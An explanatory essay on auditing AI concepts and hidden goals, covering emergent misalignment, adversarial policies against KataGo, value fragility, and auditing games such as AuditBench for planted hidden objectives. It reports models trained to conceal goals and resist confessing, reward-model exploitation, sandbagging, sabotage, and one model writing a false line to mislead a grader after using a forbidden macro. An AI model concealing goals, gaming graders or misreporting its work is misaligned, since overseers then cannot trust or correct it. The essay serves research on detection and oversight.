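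Further evidence comes from how little information it takes to make a model broadly misaligned or to reverse the change. Wang and colleagues also produced broad misconduct in a reasoning model by rewarding it for wrong answers, although a reward carries much less information than a full example of a bad answer. They suggest that general misalignment is "easy to specify" because the model may already represent it. Training on 120 examples of secure code brought one misaligned model back to almost no bad answers. Both results would be harder to explain if the model had to build a concept of malice from scratch.

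But the concept looks more like "villain" than "wrong". Most of the ten features with the strongest effects related to sarcasm, satire or fiction, and turning up the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o sound like a comically evil character. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models and traced the features to web pages about villains and domination. Even within one model, different features produced different kinds of bad character, including one that wanted the whole world to worship it.

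Plenty of wrongdoing doesn't sound like a comic-book villain. A courteous official who hides a safety report to avoid a panic is being dishonest and may get people killed. Wang and colleagues found some evidence that models treat such cases differently from obvious villainy. When they trained GPT-4o to cheat on coding tests, it gave no bad answers on their main test of misalignment, but it became more deceptive. The toxic persona feature became somewhat more active, but a separate feature, which responded to characters lying to each other, did more to make the model claim results from tools it didn't have. A model could therefore have a good concept of villainy but a poor concept of honesty.

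The experiments also don't show that the model acquired a goal. A persona is a way of behaving, including tone and opinions, and a model can play a villain without containing anything that works as a goal pointer. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* seems to describe a change of character more than a new goal. It reports that misaligned models also lose activity in an "assistant persona" feature, and that restoring that activity brought misalignment below 1 per cent.

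The models learned about villains from human writing, so these results can't show that an AI trained on something else would form the same concept. Even fine-tuning on human writing doesn't reliably bring out the persona. When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on the web pages that most strongly activated the harmful features, the models did not consistently become misaligned, but they did when a language model had first rewritten the same material as questions and answers.

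### Do concepts have to come before values?

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue in *Concept Alignment* (2024) that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can align their values. One of their examples is a young child who thinks a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one with the same amount in it. The child and an adult may both want to share the juice fairly, but they will disagree about what is fair because the child doesn't yet understand volume.

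In a more serious example, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Rane and colleagues say that the system had no concept of someone crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Its developers could have given the car the goal of never hitting a pedestrian and checked that the goal pointer led to "pedestrian", and the car would still have been dangerous.

Rane and colleagues also use a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part", or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and no amount of pointing would settle which. Rane and colleagues conclude that an AI's fluent use of a word is not enough to show that it has the human concept. They think the standard of proof should be higher for an AI than for another person, because people can assume that other people have similar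 bodies and experiences.

The argument is convincing for concepts like volume and pedestrian. It is weaker for harm or consent, where the concept is hard to separate from the value. Two people may agree on all the facts about a frightened patient and still disagree about whether the patient consented, perhaps partly because they disagree about how much protection patients deserve. It may therefore be impossible to settle the concept before settling the values.

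### Whose concept?

Even people don't all have the same concepts. Rane and colleagues point out that one person may think of apples as sweet and red, and another as sour and green. This difference rarely causes trouble, but people can also mean quite different things by "love" or "democracy".

People vary even in simple judgements about objects. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), people disagreed enough that even the best possible predictions of a person's odd-one-out choice would be right about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The human dimensions in Du and colleagues' study are therefore an average over thousands of people, most of them probably English-speaking and comfortable with technology. Whether something belongs to a category can also be a matter of degree. In one of the experiments that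 Shani and colleagues used, people rated a dress as a good example of clothing and a plaster as a poor one.

The human concept of consent is therefore probably a range of versions. If nearly everyone agrees that a patient didn't consent, an AI that classifies the case as consent is wrong. If people are evenly divided, either answer falls within the human range, and someone has to decide whose version the AI should use, because interpretability tools can't determine that.

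An AI may not share a human concept even if each of its answers falls within the range of answers people give. Boggust and colleagues note that a shared human classification may not exactly match how any individual organises things. An AI could similarly take a strict view of consent in hospitals and a lax view in rented flats, with many people sharing each view but nobody holding both.

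## How exact must the match between two concepts be?

How exact the match must be depends mainly on how hard a system searches for outcomes that score well, and on whether people can correct it afterwards. A slightly wrong concept can be good enough for an AI that only sorts ordinary cases, but an AI that picks the best of a huge number of plans may choose the kind of case where its concept is wrong.

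A near-miss concept is an AI concept that agrees with a human one on ordinary cases but differs from it on unusual ones. The cases that matter here are those where nearly everyone would say the AI had made a mistake, not those that people disagree about, such as borderline examples of consent.

### One case in ten thousand

Suppose a hospital AI looks for the quickest way to carry out an operation and considers only plans in which the patient consents. Its concept of consent matches people's except in 1 case in 10,000, when a patient signs the form while too heavily sedated to understand it and the AI still counts this as consent.

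An auditor who checks n random cases has a 1 − 0.9999ⁿ chance of seeing at least one disagreement. With 1,000 cases, the auditor would see none about 90 per cent of the time. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, the auditor would need to check about 30,000 cases, which would take 500 hours at a minute each.

Now suppose the AI compares a million possible plans for one operation. If these resemble the auditor's cases, about 100 of them involve a signature from a sedated patient. If those 100 score no better than the rest, the chance that the AI picks one is 1 in 10,000. But they may well be quicker, because sedated patients don't ask questions. Suppose the scores of both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. If the 100 bad plans score two standard deviations better on average, one of them scores highest about a fifth of the time. At three standard deviations, this happens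 about nine times in ten. If the 100 bad plans are all quicker than the rest, the AI always picks one of them.

This mismatch is tiny by the usual measure. The conditional entropy, which is the average uncertainty about the AI's verdict once you know the human one, is at most

0.0001 × log₂(10,000) + 0.9999 × log₂(1/0.9999) ≈ 0.0015 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees only a small average error for natural latents, so it doesn't rule out a mismatch like this one. To expect fewer than one bad plan in a million, we would need a disagreement rate below 1 in a million, or about 0.00002 bits. To be 95 per cent confident of that rate, an auditor would have to check about three million random cases and find no disagreement. In general, such an audit has to cover about three times as many cases as the planner will consider.

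### The Go programs that misjudged rings

Something similar happened in the board game Go. Players place stones on a grid and capture a group by occupying every empty point next to it. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it. Beginners learn this early, so we might expect programs far stronger than any human to have learned it too.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before the capture. The opponent won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72 per cent of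 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer.

The attacker was otherwise weak enough to lose to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its game records and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90 per cent of games.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its practice games, 0.08 per cent at first, from positions with these rings. The original attacker then lost nearly every game. But after further training, the attacker won 47 per cent of games against the improved KataGo, using a slightly different ring.

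Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after KataGo had practised for longer, along with two others. In each test, the program examined 65,536 positions per move and faced an attacker trained against it:

- KataGo's May 2024 version, with much more practice on rings, lost 56 per cent of games.
- A version that had gone through nine rounds of attack and defence lost 42 per cent.
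- A new program built on a transformer, instead of the convolutional network that KataGo uses, lost 78 per cent.

Training against a known attack worked well but didn't protect against new variants. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists the attacks on KataGo among the imperfections of such programs.

Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo to analyse games since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before. KataGo's judgements about which groups were alive must have seemed right in almost every position people showed it. Its developer suggested that the network had learned a local rule that fails on larger groups. For example, a rule that passes information from each stone to its neighbours could go wrong on a ring, because the information returns to where it started. The transformer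 program also failed, which makes it less likely that the convolutional design caused the flaw.

Human players find the different ring attacks similar and about equally easy to stop. Tseng and colleagues found that a network could defend against some of them and still lose to another. People seem to have a single concept of a living group that covers all these cases, while the network seems to have something that covers only some of them but gives the same answers in normal play.

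Go differs from the hospital example in two ways. An opponent had to steer KataGo into rings, but an AI that searches for the highest-scoring plan can reach the cases where its concept is wrong through its own search. The rules of Go also determine whether a group is alive, and exact solvers can prove it for some positions, while no such solver exists for consent.

### Is value fragile?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that people could lose nearly everything they care about because of a small error in an AI's values. One of his examples is a mind with almost all human values but no boredom. It might find the best possible experience and repeat it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of discovery without caring whether it had discovered anything. Yudkowsky doesn't think every omission would be this bad, but he thinks several would be.

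In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) replies that leaving out a whole component is a large error that systems trained on many examples tend not to make. Human faces could be called fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but AI systems that learn to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. A person writing down human values from memory, by contrast, might forget boredom. Grace also points out that people's own values differ, so some distance from any one person's values must be tolerable. Nobody knows how much distance is tolerable.

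Grace is right that Yudkowsky's examples provide little evidence about small errors. But the face generators are good evidence only about ordinary cases, because they produce typical faces rather than searching for the image that some network rates as most face-like. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith similarly expects that classifying unusual photographs of cats takes a less exact concept than creating the most cat-like image possible, since the second task optimises for the concept directly.

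Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that an AI with long-term goals needs exactly the right values if it will optimise for them extremely hard. He thinks people should avoid building such an AI and aim for one that follows instructions safely. He argues that slightly wrong concepts may be good enough for that. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which leads to the same behaviour as honesty in training but differs from it in certain cases. This AI isn't necessarily dangerous, because schmonesty may also agree with honesty in the new situations that matter. Similarly, two honest people can disagree about far-fetched cases and still both be trustworthy in an emergency.

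His main reason is that honesty usually works as a filter. An honest person rejects dishonest actions and chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than trying to maximise honesty.

The hospital AI shows why using a concept as a filter isn't enough. It also filtered plans by consent, but because it was searching for fast plans, it favoured those that the filter wrongly let through. Carlsmith recognises this problem, which AI safety researchers call the "nearest unblocked neighbor". When a rule blocks one route to a goal, the system takes the most similar route still open. He points out that even perfectly human concepts wouldn't solve it, because an AI that never lied, in exactly our sense of lying, might still find a way to take power.

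### Goals that can tolerate a near miss

A goal needs an exact boundary wherever the system has a strong reason to pursue borderline cases. "Make as many happy people as possible" is demanding in this respect, because the system will look for whatever counts as a happy person and takes the fewest resources to make. Its concept of a happy person therefore has to be accurate for the candidates that are strangest and easiest to make, as well as for the familiar ones.

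Modest goals can leave room for error. An AI that has to keep a gas above 50°C can hold it at 60°C, and will succeed even if its idea of temperature is off by a degree or two. An AI that has to find one picture of a cat can choose an obvious one. But if heating is expensive and the AI also has to save money, it will let the temperature drop towards 50°C, where an error of a degree or two can make it fail.

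Limiting the search helps in a different way, by spreading the bad plans across many operations. Suppose the hospital AI compares only 100 plans per operation, so that it finds a plan with a sedated signature in about 1 operation in 100. Over 10,000 operations it still considers a million plans, including about 100 bad ones, but mostly one at a time. If the staff notice the first time it chooses one, they can correct the AI before it chooses another. This helps much less if the harm is irreversible or hard to see.

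An AI that accepts correction can likewise be wrong about many things, as long as it is right about what counts as a correction. It might obey every typed command to stop but not count a nurse unplugging a machine as an instruction. This error would matter most when the AI had a strong reason to carry on. Carlsmith thinks such errors are less likely to be catastrophic, because an AI that misapplies an instruction may behave oddly without trying to seize power. He says he has not seen an argument that this sort of deference is fragile in the way long-term values may be. Even so, he describes relying on powerful AIs with alien motives as "extremely scary".

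### Searching for disagreements

Since random checks are so inefficient, an auditor could search directly for cases where the AI and people disagree. The Go attackers did this, but it took a lot of computing. Wang and colleagues used about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's own training. Tseng and colleagues later trained one attacker with less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train its target, but in their nine rounds of attack and defence, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

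Searching for mistakes about consent would take more human work than searching for mistakes in Go. A program can check automatically whether an attack in Go has won, but people have to judge whether a patient consented. An auditor could train a second model to predict people's verdicts, then ask people to check only the cases where its predictions differ from the first model's. This would save a lot of human time, but it would miss any error that both models made.

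Failing to find a weakness also doesn't show that there is none. Wang and colleagues' first attack tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. They blocked that trick completely, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. When they ran the same training method again, it produced the ring attack.

An auditor can learn more from a small sample by measuring how likely each case is to go wrong. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this for harmful answers from language models. Each query has some probability of producing a harmful answer. Let Q(n) be the probability that only 1 query in n reaches or exceeds. They found that −log Q(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, if Q is 1 in a million for n = 100 and 1 in 10,000 for n = 1,000, then −log Q has shrunk by a third. If the pattern continues, Q will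 be about 1 in 460 for n = 10,000 and about 1 in 60 for n = 100,000.

Misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. The method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. A planner breaks that assumption if it seeks out unusual cases because they score well.

### Contrast cases and changes inside the model

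Contrast cases are pairs that differ in only one respect, which either should or shouldn't change the verdict. To test an AI's concept of consent, an auditor might describe the same patient signing the same form, once awake and once sedated. If the AI treats both as consent, that one pair has revealed the error, which would take about 30,000 random cases to find.

The difficulty is knowing what to vary. With 50 features, an auditor could test 50 single changes, 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three. The auditor also has to think of the right features, and few people would have thought to test whether a Go program could recognise a living group when it formed a ring.

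After someone finds an error, contrast cases can help locate its source. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, which was enough to break the ring. The activity was similar up to layer 25 but differed sharply in a few channels of layer 26. Practice on rings had changed the same channels. This suggests that the channels are involved in the mistake, but showing that they cause it would require altering them and checking whether KataGo's judgement changed.

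An auditor can make that kind of change to a concept too. They could copy the AI's internal activity for "consent" from the awake patient's case into one where the patient refuses, and see whether the AI now accepts the plan. If its decision doesn't change, the auditor has probably found the wrong variable, or the AI isn't using it to decide.

Changes inside a model can also make rare errors common enough to study. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) first shows how rare some harmful answers are. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

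To estimate such rates from few answers, they shifted the model's internal activity in a direction that made harmful answers more likely. They then weighted each answer by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one. If the altered model gives harmful answers half the time, and each is 5,000 times as likely as in the original model, the original rate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method could estimate rates of about that size from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from the unaltered model would contain no harmful ones about 95 per cent of the time.

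An auditor could use the same approach to estimate how often an AI would accept a plan that lacks real consent. They would first need examples of plans with and without real consent to find a suitable direction, and a reliable way to judge the results. They would also have to repeat the estimate for many versions of each case, because Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude.

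## What have audits of hidden goals found, and at what cost?

Auditors have found hidden goals that researchers planted in language models, but not reliably. In the largest set of tests, an AI auditor with the best available tool identified the planted behaviour 58 per cent of the time, and on the hardest models no tool helped much. Researchers could describe each goal in a sentence, so the tests show how much work an audit takes when people already have a concept that fits the goal.

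### The auditing game

Most of the evidence comes from versions of a game that Evan Hubinger described in 2019 in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. One researcher changes a network, for example so that it classifies images containing both dogs and cats as rifles. A second researcher gets only the changed network and has to work out what was changed using interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time, hoped that people who could reliably win this game would also catch problems that nobody had planted.

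Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to goals in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly. A reward model is a network that stands in for human raters during training, so this goal resembles "looks honest to a rater".

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model acquired the goal. The model's training text included invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as liking recipes with chocolate, and others were harmful, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to hide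 this.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that played this game found the hidden objective. It contrasts this with a game about models that deliberately underperform on tests, where auditors who could not look inside the models failed to identify the underperforming ones.

Human teams can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore gave the same game to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent won 13 per cent of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Four independent attempts at 13 per cent each would include a right answer about as often, so much of the difficulty may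 lie in recognising it. These figures may be too high, since Anthropic had developed the agent on the same game.

### Turning internal activity into words

A probe is the simplest tool for connecting a network's internal activity to a human concept. Researchers choose a concept, such as "true statement", and collect texts that do and don't match it. They record the network's activity on each text and fit a formula, usually a weighted sum, that predicts which texts match. If the formula also works on new texts, the activity contains information about the concept, though the network may not use that information. The auditor has to think of the concept first, so a probe for "honesty" won't reveal an unexpected goal.

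Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of concepts in advance, but a person or a language model has to label the features afterwards by reading the texts that activate each one most strongly and writing down what they have in common. The usual test of a label is whether it predicts where else the feature will be active. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a label can pass this test by describing something that tends to accompany what the feature responds to. The method also assumes that features correspond to concepts people can name, but the autoencoder's training doesn't reward that correspondence.

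Newer tools produce the words directly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it. They used about a million examples with known answers, such as questions about the instructions the other model had received or the words just before or after a passage. They then tested these "oracles" on models that other researchers had trained to hide something. When a model gave hints about a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. But the oracles are often wrong, and they answer even when they have little evidence.

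The natural language autoencoders developed by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't need known answers. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, describes a piece of internal activity in English. A second copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt activity is close to the original. The versions for three Claude models recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activity.

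That reward doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting from that style. The method therefore assumes that English has words for whatever the activity contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that some of it may be impossible to put into words, and give the example of a model that can't state the trigger for its own hidden behaviour.

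### Does a good reconstruction mean a good description?

Šekrst and Geld argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the activity, as a cloakroom ticket identifies a coat without describing it. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found some evidence that better reconstruction doesn't always bring better descriptions. They scored descriptions of activity in a small model, Qwen3-8B, on several tasks resembling audits. Every score rose early in training, but two later fell while reconstruction kept improving. One of these measured whether the descriptions mentioned a plausible method for a mathematics problem that the model had solved without writing out the steps.

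The descriptions also contain many false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a description of a text about Korean history might name a king the text never mentioned. General themes were right more often than details, and true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring words, so the researchers look for recurring themes and check them by other means. Bazzani and Mossing found that rewarding true claims throughout training made the descriptions vague, but doing so only briefly at the end made them more accurate.

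A stronger check is to change the internal activity and see whether behaviour changes as the description predicts. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced an internal feature labelled "Texas" with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested a description of Claude planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's activity. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time.

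Even this check can leave the concept uncertain. In another test, the user asked Claude for odd numbers, but a note in the prompt indicated that even numbers would be rewarded, and Claude gave even ones. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made odd answers much more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured what the model believed about its reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that a mere representation of the instructions, or a leaning towards certain outputs, would respond to the change in the same way. The difference matters to an auditor because the result is evidence about the model's goal only if the first reading is right.

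### Finding the goal without the training data

In the original game, auditing agents relied heavily on the model's training data. They could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the invented Oxford documents, but failed with one trained on text without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the successful autoencoder worked partly as a search engine for incriminating documents.

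They repeated the game with tools trained only on generic text. Agents using the natural language autoencoder could now discover that the model was knowingly exploiting flaws in reward models, even with no access to its training data. Typically, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them, and it didn't reliably help.

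This is a real advance, but the researchers trained both tools at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned particular biases of the model but not reward models. The verbaliser also began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it too had learned about the Oxford paper. An auditor can copy a suspect model in the same way, but wouldn't normally know which layer to examine.

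### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. For each behaviour, they trained two models on sample conversations and two on 40,000 documents describing it. They then trained each of the 56 models not to confess, using one of two methods.

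An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
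| Supplying the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best methods don't look inside the model. Tools that look inside were useful mainly on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They raised the average success rate on those models from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing.

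Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 8 when autoencoder features about AI governance suggested what to ask, and in 14 when it used activation oracles. In another case, the features pointed to competitive programming, which was close to the answer, but the agent still had to think of the right hypothesis. It asked general questions about puzzles and code and never discovered that the model was writing fake solutions to pass tests.

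### Audits of models in development

Laboratories now use some of these tools on models they intend to release. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, descriptions of its internal activity suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, at a point in the message well before any plausible clue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. Nobody had planted this problem, and the training data supported the explanation independently.

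Other findings are harder to confirm. Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't used one. The descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead a grader. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers used the same method during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, and found apparent reasoning about a grader when neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned one.

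In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested how well Anthropic's routine audit would catch a model trying to sabotage the company. They trained three saboteurs and two harmless models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who didn't know which models were which reviewed the results. Within two hours, he classified all five models correctly and rated each saboteur more than 97 per cent likely to be one.

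The agent's own summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three. It had usually flagged sabotage correctly in individual conversations, but when it combined the results, many other odd behaviours obscured these examples. The saboteurs were also fairly easy to catch because the researchers hadn't trained them to hide what they were doing. The audit relied on behaviour, so it shows that a person can recognise sabotage in a transcript but doesn't show that anyone can read the goal inside the model.

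### Goals in small agents

Small agents that learn by trial and error allow a more direct test of whether there is a goal to read. *Searching for Goals* examines an agent with about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a game of exploration, fighting and crafting. The aim was to find the agent's current goal and replace it, as in Wentworth's plan to retarget an AI's search.

Probes trained on the agent's internal activity could predict which of several likely goals it would pursue. Probes trained directly on the game's state did about as well, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often make the next sensible step obvious. This comparison alone doesn't rule out an internal goal, since the agent could represent something an observer could also infer from the game. But pushing the agent's activity along the directions found by the first set of probes didn't make it pursue other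 goals.

Changing the agent's weights, or parameters, worked better. The author trained copies of the agent for new rewards, such as killing cows or building bridges over water, then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough to make the original agent do as well on the new task as the trained copy. Even 500 weights is ten times the size of Carlsmith's hypothetical goal pointer, and this network was 200,000 times smaller than the one he imagined.

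The agent also seemed to use different weights for different goals, whereas the pointer picture predicts a single slot that can hold any of them. The author concludes that the agent has partly retargetable reflexes, such as a tendency to attack a nearby cow, but no long-term planning that someone could redirect. An auditor looking for a goal pointer in this agent would probably not find one.

*Searching for Goals* also describes a small agent in a maze that had an internal representation of something imperfectly related to its intended goal. Researchers could change the agent's behaviour by altering that representation. Another small agent plans far ahead by searching both forwards and backwards, but its environment made it impractical to test whether the search could serve a new goal. Trained networks can therefore contain goal-like representations and plan far ahead, but none of these experiments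 shows a planner whose goal researchers could read and replace.

### Only goals that people can state

To run an auditing game, researchers have to know the right answer. In AuditBench, researchers wrote a description of each behaviour, and a language model turned it into conversations or documents for training. After the audit, another language model compared the auditor's guesses with the original behaviour. Every planted goal therefore started as a human concept that fits in a sentence, and an auditor won by producing a similar sentence.

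A 58 per cent success rate is thus an estimate of how often audits succeed when the goal has a short human description. The games provide no estimate for other goals. Researchers could plant a goal that nobody can name, for instance by rewarding a model for high scores from a network with random weights. But they would need another way to grade the audit, such as asking the auditor to predict which of two outcomes the model would prefer.

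Planting a goal can also leave traces that make it easier to find. The best method in AuditBench, which has the model continue raw text, succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models trained on documents, probably because it made them reproduce something like those documents. It worked much less well on models trained on conversations. A goal that emerged gradually from ordinary training might leave no such text to recover.

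The training method matters enough that two later projects study it directly. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) trains each of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, into models in seven ways, and concludes that the results of interpretability tools depend strongly on the method. *How to train your model organism* (2026) finds that measures of a test model's realism correlate with how easy the model is to audit. Neither project can show which method best imitates an unintended goal.

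Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had planted. They collected unexpected answers from two language models and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders had all helped in games with planted behaviours, but here the agent predicted no better with any of them than it did from reading the conversation alone. The behaviours were mostly mistakes and odd choices, not long-term goals, but the result is reason to doubt that success in the games will carry over to ordinary models.

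### What remains to be paid for

Finding an AI's goal takes work even when the AI has the right concept. Training a natural language autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B took 16 GPUs a day and a half, or 576 GPU-hours, not counting the initial training on summaries. Training an activation oracle for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B took 90 GPU-hours on newer chips. But oracles answer only the questions auditors ask, and they can build a plausible answer around a leading question.

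Reading a description of every token also takes a lot of work. The autoencoder produces about 500 tokens of description for each token it examines, so a 10,000-token conversation would produce 5 million. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the amount of text by averaging the activity over many tokens before describing it. Averaging made it easier to detect that a model was inventing facts, because the signs ran through the whole invented passage, but harder to find a secret word, which showed up mainly at the start of the answer. An auditor who doesn't yet know the goal can't tell which kind of signal to expect.

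Auditors also have to spend effort ruling out goals that the model doesn't have. In its instructions for an auditor, *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) warns that, under one prompt, even a model with no planted behaviour will invent a goal, usually a generic one that changes from answer to answer. In AuditBench, pushing models towards honesty often made them admit to misconduct they hadn't been trained for, so the agent followed false leads.

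AuditBench agents also know that there is something to find, while a real auditor doesn't. Suppose 1 model in 100 has a hidden goal, and an audit detects it 58 per cent of the time but also raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of harmless models. Only about 1 alarm in 10 would be real, so most of the auditor's time would go on investigating false alarms. A clean result would reduce the chance of a hidden goal from 1 per cent to about 0.4 per cent, offering little reassurance.

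Finally, the auditor has to confirm that the goal drives behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found that the tools' output nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour it caused. But when a prompt change altered the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly connected the two in only 0.6 per cent of cases, so the agent had to guess the connection from the presence of both.

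Experiments can establish it much more reliably, and they are cheap when the behaviour is easy to reproduce. Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error only once in 30 attempts, so the names were evidently causing it. A full investigation of this kind costs one or two dollars, but it starts from a behaviour that has already appeared. To test a goal that would affect behaviour only in some rare situation, the auditor has to work out what that situation is and build a version of it that the model doesn't recognise as a test.

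## What does it cost to check a goal that refers to a concept people lack?

The work needed to check such a goal depends on how far the concept is from the ones people already have. In the auditing games, every planted goal could be stated in a sentence, but an AI's goal could refer to an alien concept, one with no close human counterpart. People may be able to explain such a concept in familiar terms, which takes time but no new ideas. If they can't, they may still be able to learn it from examples, as they would learn a new game. Some concepts may be so large or strange that nobody could learn them in practice.

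The goal pointer is equally short in all these cases, because its length doesn't depend on whether any person has the concept.

### Spelling a concept out

Suppose a hospital AI aims to get as many patients as possible into a state that it represents with a single internal variable. Doctors have no word for this state, but it amounts to a combination of 50 conditions that they understand, such as "can climb a flight of stairs" and "has someone at home". If the AI and the doctors share about a million concepts, picking out one condition takes about 20 bits, so all 50 take about 1,000 bits, plus a few more for the logic that joins them. The full description is about 50 times as long as the label for one shared concept, but it takes only a page or so of English.

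Testing the description takes more work than writing it, because every condition adds a boundary that someone has to locate, such as how many stairs make a flight or whether a helpful neighbour counts as someone at home. Testing one case on each side of all 50 boundaries takes 100 cases. If pairs of conditions can interact, testing all four yes-or-no combinations for each pair takes 4,900 cases. If any combination of the 50 could matter, a complete check would take 2^50 cases, or about 10^15.

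Small mismatches also add up. If the doctors and the AI disagree about each condition in only 1 case in 1,000, they could disagree about the whole concept in up to 5 per cent of cases.

This calculation illustrates how the work grows, but it isn't based on measurements. Nobody knows how many human concepts it usually takes to define an alien one, and in practice a few conditions might settle nearly every case. The auditor also has an advantage over the people who defined a human as a featherless biped. The AI's concept already contains the exceptions, so the auditor can look for them there instead of having to think of them all.

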